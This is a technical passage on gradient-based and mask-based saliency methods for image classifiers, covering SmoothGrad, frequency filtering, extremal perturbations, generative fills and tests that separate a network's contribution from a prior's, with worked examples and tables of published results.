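SmoothGrad, one of the most widely used saliency methods, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph:

map = E[∂s/∂x at x₀ + z], where z is Gaussian noise

This average is also the gradient of the noise-averaged score, so SmoothGrad favours sensitivity that persists when the image changes a little, roughly as random transformations do in activation maximisation.

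Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain the effect by treating the score as a sum of waves. These waves describe how the score varies with the value of one pixel, not patterns across the picture. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, which exaggerates small, rapid waves. Averaging over noise weakens the fastest waves most. Together, they emphasise a middle band of frequencies whose position depends on the amount of noise.

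A score with two pixels shows the consequence:

s(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + 2x₂

The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.1, but at x₁ = 0 it adds 5 to the gradient. The table gives each pixel's SmoothGrad value at that point and the average of the squared gradient, which some methods use instead.

| Noise σ | First pixel | Second pixel | First pixel, squared | Second pixel, squared |
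|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 36 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 4.0 | 2 | 21 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2 | 13.5 | 4 |

The first pixel looks three times as important as the second without noise, but half as important at σ = 0.1. The network and the photograph are the same, so which pixel ranks first depends on the noise level. Neither ranking is wrong, because the noiseless one describes the effect of a tiny change and the noisy one describes the effect of a moderate change.

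Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a similar reversal for squared gradients. They recommend squaring because positive and negative gradients can otherwise cancel when averaged, which loses evidence. In this example, however, squaring also prevents the ripple from cancelling, and the first pixel ranks highest at every noise level.

The choice of σ should not depend on which map looks most convincing. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose setting it by how well the frequency band it emphasises matches the network's own frequencies, or combining maps from several noise levels. A simpler precaution is to make maps at a few noise levels and trust only the regions that remain prominent in all of them. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) argues more generally that smoothing makes a map clearer but may make it less faithful to the original model.

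### Filtering out fine patterns

Noise leaves much of the grain in a saliency map, because strided layers and max-pooling create fine patterns across the picture, whatever the noise level. A prior on the change can remove these patterns by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels:

w·d − λ(‖d‖² + γ‖∇d‖²)

where ∇d contains the differences. The best change is (I − γΔ)⁻¹w/(2λ), which is the gradient after the Sobolev filter that Baust and colleagues used in activation maximisation. The blurred map thus shows the best change among those that vary gradually from pixel to pixel.

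Muzellec and colleagues apply a sharper version, FORGrad. It splits the gradient into waves across the picture, removes those above a cut-off frequency, and computes the saliency map from the rest. This is equivalent to an infinite penalty on waves above the cut-off and no extra penalty on the others. In one of their examples, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image, which removes every wave shorter than about 22 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. A cut-off of 5 made the map too diffuse.

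They chose the cut-off for each network and method by maximising faithfulness, a measure based on two experiments. The deletion experiment removes pixels from the photograph in order of saliency, and a good map makes the class probability fall quickly. The insertion experiment adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly. Faithfulness is the insertion result minus the deletion result.

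The table shows faithfulness before and after filtering, measured on 1,280 ImageNet photographs that were not used to choose the cut-off. The last row shows Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight line from a reference image, such as a black one, to the photograph.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
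| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| Averaged squared gradients | 0.36 → 0.36 | −0.02 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |

Filtering improves SmoothGrad a lot on ResNet50, even though SmoothGrad already averages over noise. This makes sense if the two kinds of smoothing remove different things: SmoothGrad averages over pixel values, while the filter averages over positions. Filtering barely helps the plain gradient on the vision transformer, which has no max-pooling to create the patterns, and it makes Integrated Gradients worse on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network.

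Filtered gradients are also fast to compute, taking 0.89 seconds for 100 photographs on ResNet50. RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of each photograph and records the effect on the prediction, had the highest faithfulness on that network, 0.41, but took 626 seconds.

Filtering the gradient before taking its absolute value can produce a different saliency map from filtering afterwards. If the gradient alternates between 4 and −4 from pixel to pixel, filtering first gives zero everywhere, while filtering the finished map gives 4 everywhere, even though changing those pixels uniformly would not change the score. In the published comparison on ResNet50, SmoothGrad reached 0.37 when the gradient was filtered first and 0.32 when the finished map was filtered. The plain gradient reached 0.28 either way.

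Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off on faithfulness, so a gain on that measure is weaker evidence than a gain on another. Stability under noise also improved for the plain gradient, but a third measure, μFidelity, fell from 0.40 to 0.39. μFidelity compares the total saliency of random sets of pixels with the drop in the class score when those pixels are removed. To check whether some textures score higher whatever the image, Muzellec and colleagues scored random maps. Scattered pixels reached a μFidelity of 0.31 and a smooth blob only 0.14, so grainy maps have an advantage on that measure. On faithfulness, scattered pixels scored 0.04 and the blob −0.02, so the gains don't come from smooth maps scoring higher in general. However, they placed the blobs at random, and a blob fixed in the centre, where ImageNet objects often are, would have been a harder comparison.

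Filtering did not change which methods passed a test with randomised weights, but it can remove real evidence from the map along with the artefacts. A network that responds to a fine texture, such as fabric or fur, may have a gradient made largely of high spatial frequencies, which the filter would remove.

### Changing the network instead of the map

In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) object that making a gradient map sparse after computing it often makes it less faithful to the original map. They instead train the network to have sparse gradients. The table of limits above suggests how adversarial training can do this. When the change to each pixel is bounded, the largest possible effect on the score is the sum of the absolute gradients, which is 5.1 in the example. For the score to stay stable under such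 changes, this sum must be small, so training for stability amounts to adding an L1 penalty on the gradient.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks trained with a method closely related to adversarial training. In their experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training against larger per-pixel changes gave sparser gradients. Consistent with the theory, training against L2-bounded changes did not increase sparsity. As with class images, the resulting map describes only the robust network.

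### From a map to an object

Simonyan and colleagues also used their saliency maps to find the object in a photograph. Thresholding the map is not enough, because the most salient pixels may cover only the most distinctive part, such as an animal's head. They therefore used the colours of the photograph to extend the region:

1. Take the pixels with saliency above the 95% quantile, and fit a mixture of Gaussians to their colours. This is the foreground model.
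2. Fit a second mixture to the colours of the pixels below the 30% quantile. This is the background model.
3. Label every pixel as foreground or background with GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm.
4. Keep the largest connected foreground region as the object's mask.

In a 224 × 224 image, about 2,500 pixels supply the colours for the foreground model and 15,000 supply those for the background model. The other 65% affect neither model.

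GraphCut searches for the labelling with the lowest total penalty. A pixel's penalty is higher if its colour is improbable under the colour model for its label. Neighbouring pixels with different labels add a further penalty, which is highest when their colours are similar, so the outline tends to follow edges. Suppose a pixel on an ostrich's body has a probability of 0.02 under the foreground model and 0.001 under the background model. If the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, it is 3.9 for the foreground label and 6.9 for the background label. The pixel will probably be labelled foreground, however low its saliency.

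Simonyan and colleagues entered this method in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Entrants could name five classes for each photograph and draw a box for each class. Their answer for a photograph was wrong if none of the five guesses had both the right class and a sufficiently accurate box. Simonyan and colleagues drew each box around the mask for that class.

| Entry | Used object boxes in training | Error |
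|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2013 | Yes | 29.9% |
| Saliency maps and GraphCut, 2013 | No | 46.4% |
| Simonyan and colleagues' earlier entry, 2012 | Yes | 50.0% |

Part of the 46.4% error comes from misclassification. The correct class was not among the network's top five predictions for 17.7% of the validation photographs. If the rate was similar on the test set, the box was wrong in about a third of the photographs that the network classified correctly. The result shows that a network trained only on labels contains useful information about where objects are. The comparison with 2012 doesn't show that saliency maps locate objects better than supervised training does, because the earlier entry also used a different, older type of classifier.

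The segmentation adds several assumptions about objects, and each can fail:

- The most salient pixels lie on the object. If a network recognises ships by the water, the foreground model learns the colour of water, and GraphCut outlines the sea.
- The object has a moderate size. If it fills 2% of the photograph, at least 60% of the pixels behind the foreground model come from its surroundings. If it fills 90%, at least two thirds of the pixels behind the background model come from the object.
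- The object's colours differ from the background and also appear in its most salient part. A white bear on snow breaks the first half of this assumption. A bird with a pale, salient head and a black body breaks the second, and the mask may contain only the head.
- The object is a single connected region. Keeping the largest region removes the second of two dogs, or half of a bicycle behind a post.
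- The class is present. Every map has a top 5%, even the map for a class that does not appear in the photograph, so the existence of a mask is no evidence that the network has found anything.

The sharp outline of a mask comes from the colours in the photograph. Two networks with quite different saliency maps can produce the same mask if their most salient pixels have similar colours, so a comparison between networks should use the maps rather than the masks.

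## Class saliency maps from optimised masks

A gradient describes only small changes to a photograph, and hiding an object is a large one. Mask methods make large changes directly. They keep the photograph x₀ fixed and optimise a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel:

x̃ = m·x₀ + (1 − m)·a

The network receives the edited image x̃. A pixel with a mask value of 1 is unchanged, and one with a value of 0 is replaced by the fill a, which might be a plain colour or a blurred copy of the photograph. The gradient passes through the formula for x̃ to the mask, much as it does to the transparency channel of an optimised image. The priors now apply to the mask as well, but a penalty on its area replaces the magnitude penalty, and total variation discourages abrupt changes in the mask instead of in the colours.

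Using a mask as the variable also changes what saliency means. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out that the gradient of a linear score w·x + b is w for every photograph, so it gives no information about a particular one. The derivative with respect to the mask depends on the photograph. When the whole photograph is visible, this derivative is wᵢ(x₀ᵢ − aᵢ) at pixel i, which equals gradient × input if the fill a is zero.

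The saliency map also depends on the fill, even when the network and photograph stay the same. For example, if the score is 4x₁ + x₂ and the photograph has pixel values 0.1 and 1, a fill of 0 gives derivatives of 0.4 and 1 with respect to the mask, so the second pixel matters more. If the fill is 1, the derivatives are −3.6 and 0, so the first pixel matters more and keeping it lowers the score.

### Keeping a region or deleting it

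A mask can be optimised to find either the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed (preservation) or the smallest region whose removal lowers the score (deletion). These regions differ when a photograph contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a photograph shows two seals, the score is 6 if at least one is visible, and each seal in the region adds 1 to the area penalty. The preservation region includes only one seal, because 6 − 1 is more than 6 − 2. The deletion region has to include both, because removing only one leaves the score at 6.

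Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give an example from a photograph of seals. Part of one face with its whiskers was enough for a classifier to be over 90% confident, but a much larger region had to be removed before the classifier stopped predicting the class. Saliency maps therefore need labels identifying which of the two tasks produced them.

### Fong and Vedaldi's objective

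Fong and Vedaldi mainly use deletion. Their method minimises

λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σ‖∇m‖^β + E[p_c(x̃)]

The first term adds up how much of the photograph the mask deletes, so λ₁ sets the penalty on deleted area. The second is total variation with β = 3. The third is the probability of the class after deletion, averaged over small random shifts.

The class probability, unlike the class score, also falls when another class's score rises. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, suspect that a mask can therefore easily satisfy the deletion objective in uninformative ways, by raising the score of any of the 999 other ImageNet classes. They saw more artefacts with deletion than with preservation, especially with a plain fill.

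Fong and Vedaldi tried three ways of deleting:

- A constant colour replaces the pixel with an average colour.
- Noise replaces it with a random value.
- A Gaussian blur smooths it, and the mask sets the width of the blur, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels. (The printed formula blurs most where m = 1, contrary to the convention in the rest of the paper.)

None of these ways of filling the masked region is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal note that filling a region with green may add evidence for grass, and so for animals that often stand on it. Blurring adds less evidence but also removes less, so a seashore or a mountain range may remain recognisable.

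A mask with a free value for every pixel can also exploit the network, much as an adversarial example does, instead of hiding anything. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask had fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole visible but had sharp marks in the sky. Constant colours and noise caused this more readily than blur because they allow strong contrasts.

Besides total variation, the method uses two measures to reduce artefacts. First, it optimises a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values, which it enlarges eightfold in each dimension and blurs before use. This leaves 784 numbers to optimise instead of 50,176, and none of them can change one pixel alone. Second, it shifts the image relative to the mask by up to 3 pixels in each direction, a technique called jitter.

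Each run takes 300 steps and starts from the smallest centred disc that removes 99% of the class probability that a full blur would remove. This start favours the middle of the photograph, so if two objects would serve equally well, the optimisation may well settle on the more central one.

Because the mask edits the photograph, its results are easy to test by hand. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring each in turn confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and Fong and Vedaldi found that many training photographs of the class seemed to contain spoons. Another saliency method had marked a truck's rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of the class from 0.717 to 0.850.

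They also compared eyes with feet in 3,558 animal photographs. On average, the mask kept more of the feet than of the eyes in all 76 classes. It kept 3.8 times as much for tigers, but only 1.07 times as much for bison.

### Why an area price does not transfer

The area penalty determines how much of the photograph appears in the map. Suppose four regions add 6, 3, 0.5 and 0 to the class score, and the preservation objective subtracts a fixed penalty for each region kept. A region is worth keeping if it adds more than the penalty.

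| Contributions to the score | Price per region | Regions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6, 3, 0.5, 0 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 60, 30, 5, 0 | 1 | 3 |

The last row describes a network whose scores are all ten times larger than the first network's. The relative scores of the regions are the same, but the map is 50% larger with the same area penalty. The same happens with two photographs if one gets a higher score than the other. A given penalty is therefore not comparable across images or networks, and a larger map may mean only that the scores are larger.

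Probabilities share a scale from 0 to 1, but using them doesn't remove the problem. With Fong and Vedaldi's usual penalty of 0.0001 for each of the 784 mask values, deleting everything adds a total penalty of about 0.08. This is small compared with a class probability of 0.9, but if the probability is only 0.05, the penalty is larger than any reduction that deletion could achieve.

The same penalty weight doesn't suit every method either. Chang and colleagues found that Fong and Vedaldi's method needed roughly five times the weight of their own to produce comparable-looking maps. All the methods they compared produced artefacts when the weight was low.

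### Fixing the area instead

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, replace the penalty on the mask's area with a constraint. They choose an area in advance, such as 10% of the photograph, and look for the smooth mask of that area that gives the highest class score. In the example, a mask with an area of two regions keeps the regions with scores of 6 and 3, and multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change which regions it keeps.

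A constraint has the opposite weakness. The mask must cover the full area specified, so an area of four regions would include the one that adds nothing to the score. The method therefore computes masks for several areas and reports the smallest whose score reaches a threshold, by default the score of the whole photograph. In the example, the mask needs three regions to reach the full 9.5 and two to reach 90% of it, again at either scale. The researcher still has to choose the threshold, but a fraction of the original score means much the same for any network whose score is positive.

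Gradient methods can't easily count the pixels a mask keeps, so Fong and colleagues enforce the area by sorting:

1. Sort the mask values from smallest to largest.
2. Make a target list of the same length, with zeros first and then as many ones as the chosen area allows.
3. Penalise the squared differences between the two lists.

For a target area of one half, a mask with the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4 is sorted to 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and compared with 0, 0, 1, 1, which gives a penalty of 0.34. A mask of 0.5 everywhere has the same total but a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore also pushes the values towards 0 and 1, which a constraint on the total would not do. The penalty's weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the 1,600 steps. The exact weight should matter little as long as it is large enough for the mask to meet the constraint almost exactly.

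The method makes the mask smooth by building it from small discs with soft edges. Each value on a coarse grid scales one disc, and every pixel takes the largest value that any disc gives it. Ordinary blurring takes a weighted average instead, which weakens isolated values. With weights in the proportion 0.5, 1, 0.5, blurring turns the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, whereas taking the maximum gives 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. The maximum lets a pixel stay fully visible, and the mask can never change faster than the edge of a disc. In practice the method uses a softened maximum, because a true one would pass the gradient to only one grid value per pixel.

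In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. Blurring the best 20% reduced the score about as much as blurring everything.

Fong and colleagues also used the pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on an object of the class. The table gives the percentage of hits on two photograph collections, VOC and COCO. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, makes a coarse map from the activations and gradients at a late layer.

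| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the photograph | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations clearly beat the gradient but lose to Grad-CAM in three of the four columns. A nearly binary mask has no highest point, so Fong and colleagues added the masks for four areas, blurred the sum, and scored the result rather than any single mask.

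They also report that a larger area gave at least as high a score in 98.45% of ImageNet validation photographs, and conclude that networks mostly accumulate evidence steadily. The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because it covers only areas smaller than the one that reaches the full score. Their standard areas are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so if 10% is already enough, only the 5% area is left and there is nothing to compare it with.

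Another claim is that no smaller mask gives an equally high score. This would follow if the optimisation found the best mask for every area, but gradient methods guarantee only a local optimum. The optimisation also starts afresh for each area, so the mask may jump from one region to another as the area grows. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) reports such jumps and avoids them with a small network that computes the mask from pixel coordinates. Measured against object annotations on ImageNet, the network's masks were more precise than those from extremal perturbations. On VOC, the network's precision was 0.44 and that of extremal perturbations was 0.46, which was not a significant difference.

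### Networks that output masks

Optimising a mask takes hundreds of passes through the network for each photograph. Dabkowski and Gal train a second network to produce the mask in one pass. Its training objective combines both tasks:

λ₁TV(m) + λ₂A(m) − log p_c(kept part) + λ₃ p_c(rest)^λ₄

TV is total variation and A is the average mask value. The logarithm rewards masks that keep enough of the image to show the class, and the last term penalises masks that leave evidence for the class outside. With λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3, the pressure to remove this evidence grows as less of it remains, because the slope of the last term rises from about 2.4 at a class probability of 0.5 to 38 at 0.01.

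Training the masking network on 250,000 photographs also acts as a prior. A mask optimised for one photograph can fit quirks of that photograph, but the network has to learn patterns that work on many. Dabkowski and Gal use a strong blur as the fill half the time, and a random colour with added noise otherwise, so that the network doesn't rely on one kind of fill.

The masking network also receives the name of the class to explain. At first the name had no effect, and the network always marked the dominant object. Dabkowski and Gal solved this by giving the network a false class 30% of the time and applying only the area penalty in those cases, which rewards an empty mask. The trained network produces an empty mask when given the class "Irish setter" and a photograph without one. But it was trained with labels to do this whether or not the classifier responds to something else in the photograph,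 so an empty mask is weak evidence that the classifier responded to nothing.

The trained network produces about 100 masks a second, so it would take around eight minutes to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Chang and colleagues' method optimises each mask separately, which takes about a minute per photograph, so the same set would take around five weeks.

Drawing a box around each mask gave a localisation error of 36.9% for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a box fixed in the centre. For ResNet-50 the error was 36.7%, but when Chang and colleagues tested the released version on a ResNet, they measured 47.8%. The figures evidently depend a lot on the method used to turn a mask into a box, so comparisons between papers are unreliable.

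*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) avoids this by changing one design choice at a time. With a fixed ResNet-50 classifier, masking networks trained for either preservation or deletion alone had localisation errors of about 40% to 41%. Training for preservation while also making the classifier as uncertain as possible about the rest of the photograph reduced the error to 35.7%. The paper's area penalty applies to a photograph only once the mask has achieved its aim, for example when the kept part is classified correctly. This makes the trade-off between score and area less delicate.

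Continuing to train the classifier on masked photographs reduced the error further, to 33.4%. Phang and colleagues caution that the masks then mark what any of a range of classifiers could use, and may describe the original classifier poorly.

The network needed very little training data. With ten photographs per class, its localisation error was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with all the data and the same number of training steps. This suggests that finding the main object is easy for a network with access to the classifier's late layers, and a low localisation error may show little more than that.

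### Filling the gap with a generator

Chang and colleagues object to plain fills because a classifier's behaviour on a photograph with a grey hole is weak evidence of how it behaves on ordinary photographs. Their method, FIDO, uses a generator to fill the deleted region with plausible content based on the rest of the image.

A generator requires a mask that marks each pixel as either missing or present, so pixels can't be partly deleted. FIDO therefore optimises the probability of keeping each pixel. At every step it samples several binary masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps with the generator, and runs the classifier on the resulting images. The optimised probabilities form the saliency map. When Chang and colleagues instead used the generator with Fong and Vedaldi's continuous masks, the result depended heavily on the threshold that separated missing pixels from kept ones.

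The table shows how the fill affects FIDO's maps for a ResNet. Dabkowski and Gal's Saliency Metric is computed by cropping the photograph to a box around the map and enlarging the crop. The score is the logarithm of the box's area minus the logarithm of the class probability on the crop. Lower is better in both columns.

| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
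| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual Attention GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The last fill, from the strongest generator, has the best Saliency Metric but the worst localisation. Its maps covered only a small part of the object, while the annotated boxes enclose all of it. The maps did not mostly miss the object, since a smaller share of them fell outside its box than with any other fill.

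Chang and colleagues count salient pixels outside the box as artefacts, which conflicts somewhat with their praise of FIDO for marking useful context, such as the net around a fish.

A map may also be small because the generator restores relevant parts that the mask deletes. If the mask keeps a dog's head, the generator may paint a body behind it. The classifier then receives an image of a whole dog, so the head was enough only because the generator added the rest. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) reject generated fills for this reason in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*.

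Phang and colleagues found no major benefit from filling in the masked region. For a fixed classifier, the localisation error was 36.1% without a fill, 36.2% with blur, and over 39% with either of two generators. A generated fill is best for testing what the classifier could infer from a partly hidden scene. Plain fills are better for finding which pixels the classifier uses, if several of them agree.

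### Masks over wavelets and shearlets

A smooth mask can't keep the strings of a harp and delete the child behind them, because both occupy the same small area. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues address this in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) by masking wavelets instead of pixels. A wavelet transform represents an image as a sum of small patterns, each with its own position, size and direction. The mask sets how much of each pattern to keep.

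For example, a row of four pixels with the values 9, 7, 3, 1 is the sum of an average of 5, a step that adds 3 to the left half and subtracts 3 from the right, and a fine ripple that adds and subtracts 1 within each half. Deleting the ripple gives 8, 8, 2, 2, which keeps the edge but removes the texture from the same pixels. A pixel mask with a black fill can't do this because it can only darken pixels, and the 7 has to become an 8.

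CartoonX uses a sparsity prior, which favours masks that keep few wavelets. Photographs consist largely of smooth areas separated by edges, and a few wavelets describe these well. Penalising the number of pixels instead gives rough and jittery results, according to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021). CartoonX leaves blurry areas that are hard to interpret.

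Its successor, ShearletX, adds a penalty on the brightness of the visible image, which removes blur that the classifier doesn't need. It also replaces wavelets with shearlets, elongated patterns that can follow an edge with fewer pieces. ShearletX fills the deleted coefficients with random noise and takes 300 steps per run. It is about five times slower than extremal perturbations.

Kolek and colleagues compared the two methods on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18. They scored each method by dividing the share of the class probability that remains after masking by the share of the image's information that remains. ShearletX scored higher on all three measures of information. One of these adds up the absolute pixel values of the visible image, which the brightness penalty already minimises, so a higher score was expected there. The other two are more independent of the penalty, but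 they measure each method's information in its own representation.

ShearletX can change colours that don't affect the classifier, and its maps look like sketches. They are useful for seeing which lines or textures matter, but a pixel mask makes it easier to find where in the photograph to look.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly recombine these parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still presents the hard area constraint as the way to avoid sensitivity to the weight of the area penalty, but many new methods keep the penalty.

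*Extremal Contours* (2025) puts the weight of the area penalty on a fixed scale. It replaces the class score with the cosine similarity between the network's internal representations of the original and edited images, which doesn't change when all the activations are multiplied by ten. At the best mask, enlarging the region by 1% of the image improves the similarity term by about 0.01 times the penalty weight, whatever the scale of the activations.

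The mask is a single closed curve described by 2K + 3 numbers, or 13 for K = 5. Such a curve can't break into specks, but it also can't mark two separate dogs without including the space between them. A single connected region is therefore a property of the method, not a finding about the network.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, optimise the area together with the mask. Their method, SEAMS, rescales the mask to an average value α before clipping it at 1, and minimises

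(change in the network's output)² + 2α

Because the pixels share a limited total, the masks usually become nearly binary without a separate penalty. The output can be a class probability or an internal representation. Random crops, shifts and colour changes replace total variation. In tests on vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks, Trędowicz and colleagues reported stable masks and competitive results, and found that different architectures often needed different parts of the same photograph.

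A fully deleted pixel becomes a mixture of a distorted copy of the photograph, with share α, and a blurred copy, with share 1 − α. The blurred copy makes up 75% of the fill at α = 0.25 and 95% at α = 0.05. Shrinking the mask therefore also makes the fill more like the original, and a very small mask may be enough only because the blurred scene is still there.

The penalty weight of 2 is also the same for every type of output. The squared change in one probability is at most 1, but the change in a long list of activations can be much larger. When the outputs have different scales, part of the difference between their maps comes from this fixed weight.

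Other work adapts the mask to its subject or changes the classifier. *SSplain* (2025) combines sparsity with total variation to mark thin blood vessels in retinal images. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains a masking network and the classifier together. It fills masked areas with noise and weights its five losses equally.

The methods differ in their fills, networks and tests, so none is clearly best. FIDO's results show that changing the fill alone can reverse a ranking. For an existing classifier, extremal perturbations with two or three fills are a sensible default, because the mask's area has the same meaning for every photograph. A trained masking network makes more assumptions, but is worth using when there are thousands of photographs to explain.

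### How masks fail

Scattered specks are the easiest failure to see. *EXP-CAM* (2025), which trains a network to output masks, reports that an area penalty alone often leaves isolated specks, and adds a total variation penalty to remove them. Specks suggest that the mask is exploiting the classifier, especially if the classifier remains confident when a person can't recognise anything in the edited image.

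A useful check is to blur the mask, threshold it and apply it again, which should remove the effect of any pattern of fine specks. When Fong and Vedaldi simplified their masks this way on 5,000 photographs, the class probability still fell quickly, even with fills that the optimisation had not used. If the effect disappears, the usual remedy is a coarser mask or a higher weight on total variation.

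Too much smoothing gives blobs wider than the object. The outline of the mask then cuts across edges in the photograph and is about as wide around a thin pole as around a dog. Fong and Vedaldi found that their method gave no useful map for very small objects, and they blamed the area and total variation penalties. A wide blob shows only that something inside it matters. Smaller discs or a finer grid can narrow down which part, but may bring back the specks.

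A mask can also draw a new object. In Kolek and colleagues' experiments, one preservation mask optimised without a smoothness prior drew the outline of a barn that was not in the photograph. The classifier recognised this barn, so the score was high, but the map did not explain the original prediction. Kolek and colleagues measure the problem by dividing the number of edges that appear only in the edited image by the number of edges in the photograph. This ratio was very high for unsmoothed pixel masks, close to zero for smooth masks, and slightly higher for ShearletX than for smooth masks.

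Masking shearlets provably can't create new edges in a continuous image, and the low counts of new edges suggest that this nearly holds for digital ones. The proof doesn't rule out a new object made of existing edges. In a photograph of coat hangers that a classifier had labelled a crab, ShearletX showed a crab-like shape. The classifier may have responded to that shape, or the mask may have made the shape by removing the lines around it. Counting edges can't distinguish these explanations, but it would help to delete the shape's lines from the full photograph and check whether the "crab" score falls.

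Dependence on the fill is harder to notice because each map can look convincing by itself. It becomes visible if the marked region moves when the optimisation is repeated with another fill. If a region appears with a grey fill but not with blur or noise, the classifier may be detecting the contrast between the region and the grey. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) tries to prevent this dependence during training by putting random content behind the kept region and requiring the same prediction.

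## Testing what came from the network and what from the prior

Several tests can help separate the network's contribution to an image or map from the prior's. It makes sense to start with those that take the least work. Changing the prior takes only a few more runs of the optimisation, and randomising the network requires a second copy of it. The later tests need human participants or a network trained to contain a known fault.

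### Changing the prior

Changing the prior should alter patterns that come from it and preserve those that come from the network. This test is informative only if the change could have affected the pattern. In a network without biases, for example, the weight λ of a squared penalty affects only the contrast, so finding the same pattern at ten values of λ doesn't show that it comes from the network.

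*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports that class images such as "banana", "bison" and "zebra" were broadly stable across weight decay values and other regularisation settings. One of its examples uses Inception-V3, whose normalisation layers act like biases, so this stability was not guaranteed. However, changing a penalty's strength is a milder test than changing its exponent or replacing a pixel penalty with a generator.

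Changing the reference colour, towards which the penalty pulls every pixel, gives a clearer test. The table shows how the final values of three pixels change under the penalty λ(x − a)², with λ = 0.5, when the reference value a moves from 0 to 4.

| Pixel's contribution to the score | Final value, a = 0 | Final value, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4 | 8 |
| None | 0 | 4 |
| −10x² | 0 | 0.19 |

When the reference is 0, the last two pixels are both grey. When the reference is 4, the pixel without influence takes the new colour, while the pixel that must be grey for a high score barely changes. The first pixel also changes colour but stays 4 away from the reference, and other pixels like it should do the same.

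Colours can also carry over from the starting image, especially without a magnitude penalty. Repeating the ascent from noise and from an average photograph of another class shows which colours depend on the starting image.

Repeating the ascent with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. If a certain object appears in 30% of runs, three runs will all miss it about 34% of the time, and ten runs about 3%. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out the prior as the source, because a generator that always draws grass under a lawn mower will draw it whatever the seed.

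Offert describes how Gabriel Goh used a generator to visualise a classifier that Yahoo had built to detect pornography. The images that the classifier rated least pornographic showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery, and Goh concluded that landscapes had probably served as negative examples in training. That is plausible, but the generator might also favour landscapes regardless of the classifier. Offert recommends showing many images instead of one, which would reveal variation between runs but not a bias that all the runs share. Running the same generator on unrelated units would be a better check, because anything that appears in the images for many of them probably comes from the prior.

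Photographs retrieved from a dataset need similar care. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a researcher keeps every photograph that activates a unit above some threshold, many of them may lie just above it. A small change in the threshold can then change many of the examples and lead the researcher to interpret the unit differently.

For saliency maps, the settings to vary include the noise level, the fill and the reference image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists common reference choices, including all zeros, the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy. Integrated Gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference. If the reference is black, every black pixel gets a value of zero, so the map cannot mark the body of a black beetle however much the network relies on it. The survey also cites a comparison of six attribution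 methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so a single map is a poor guide to what another reasonable method would have shown.

### Randomising the network

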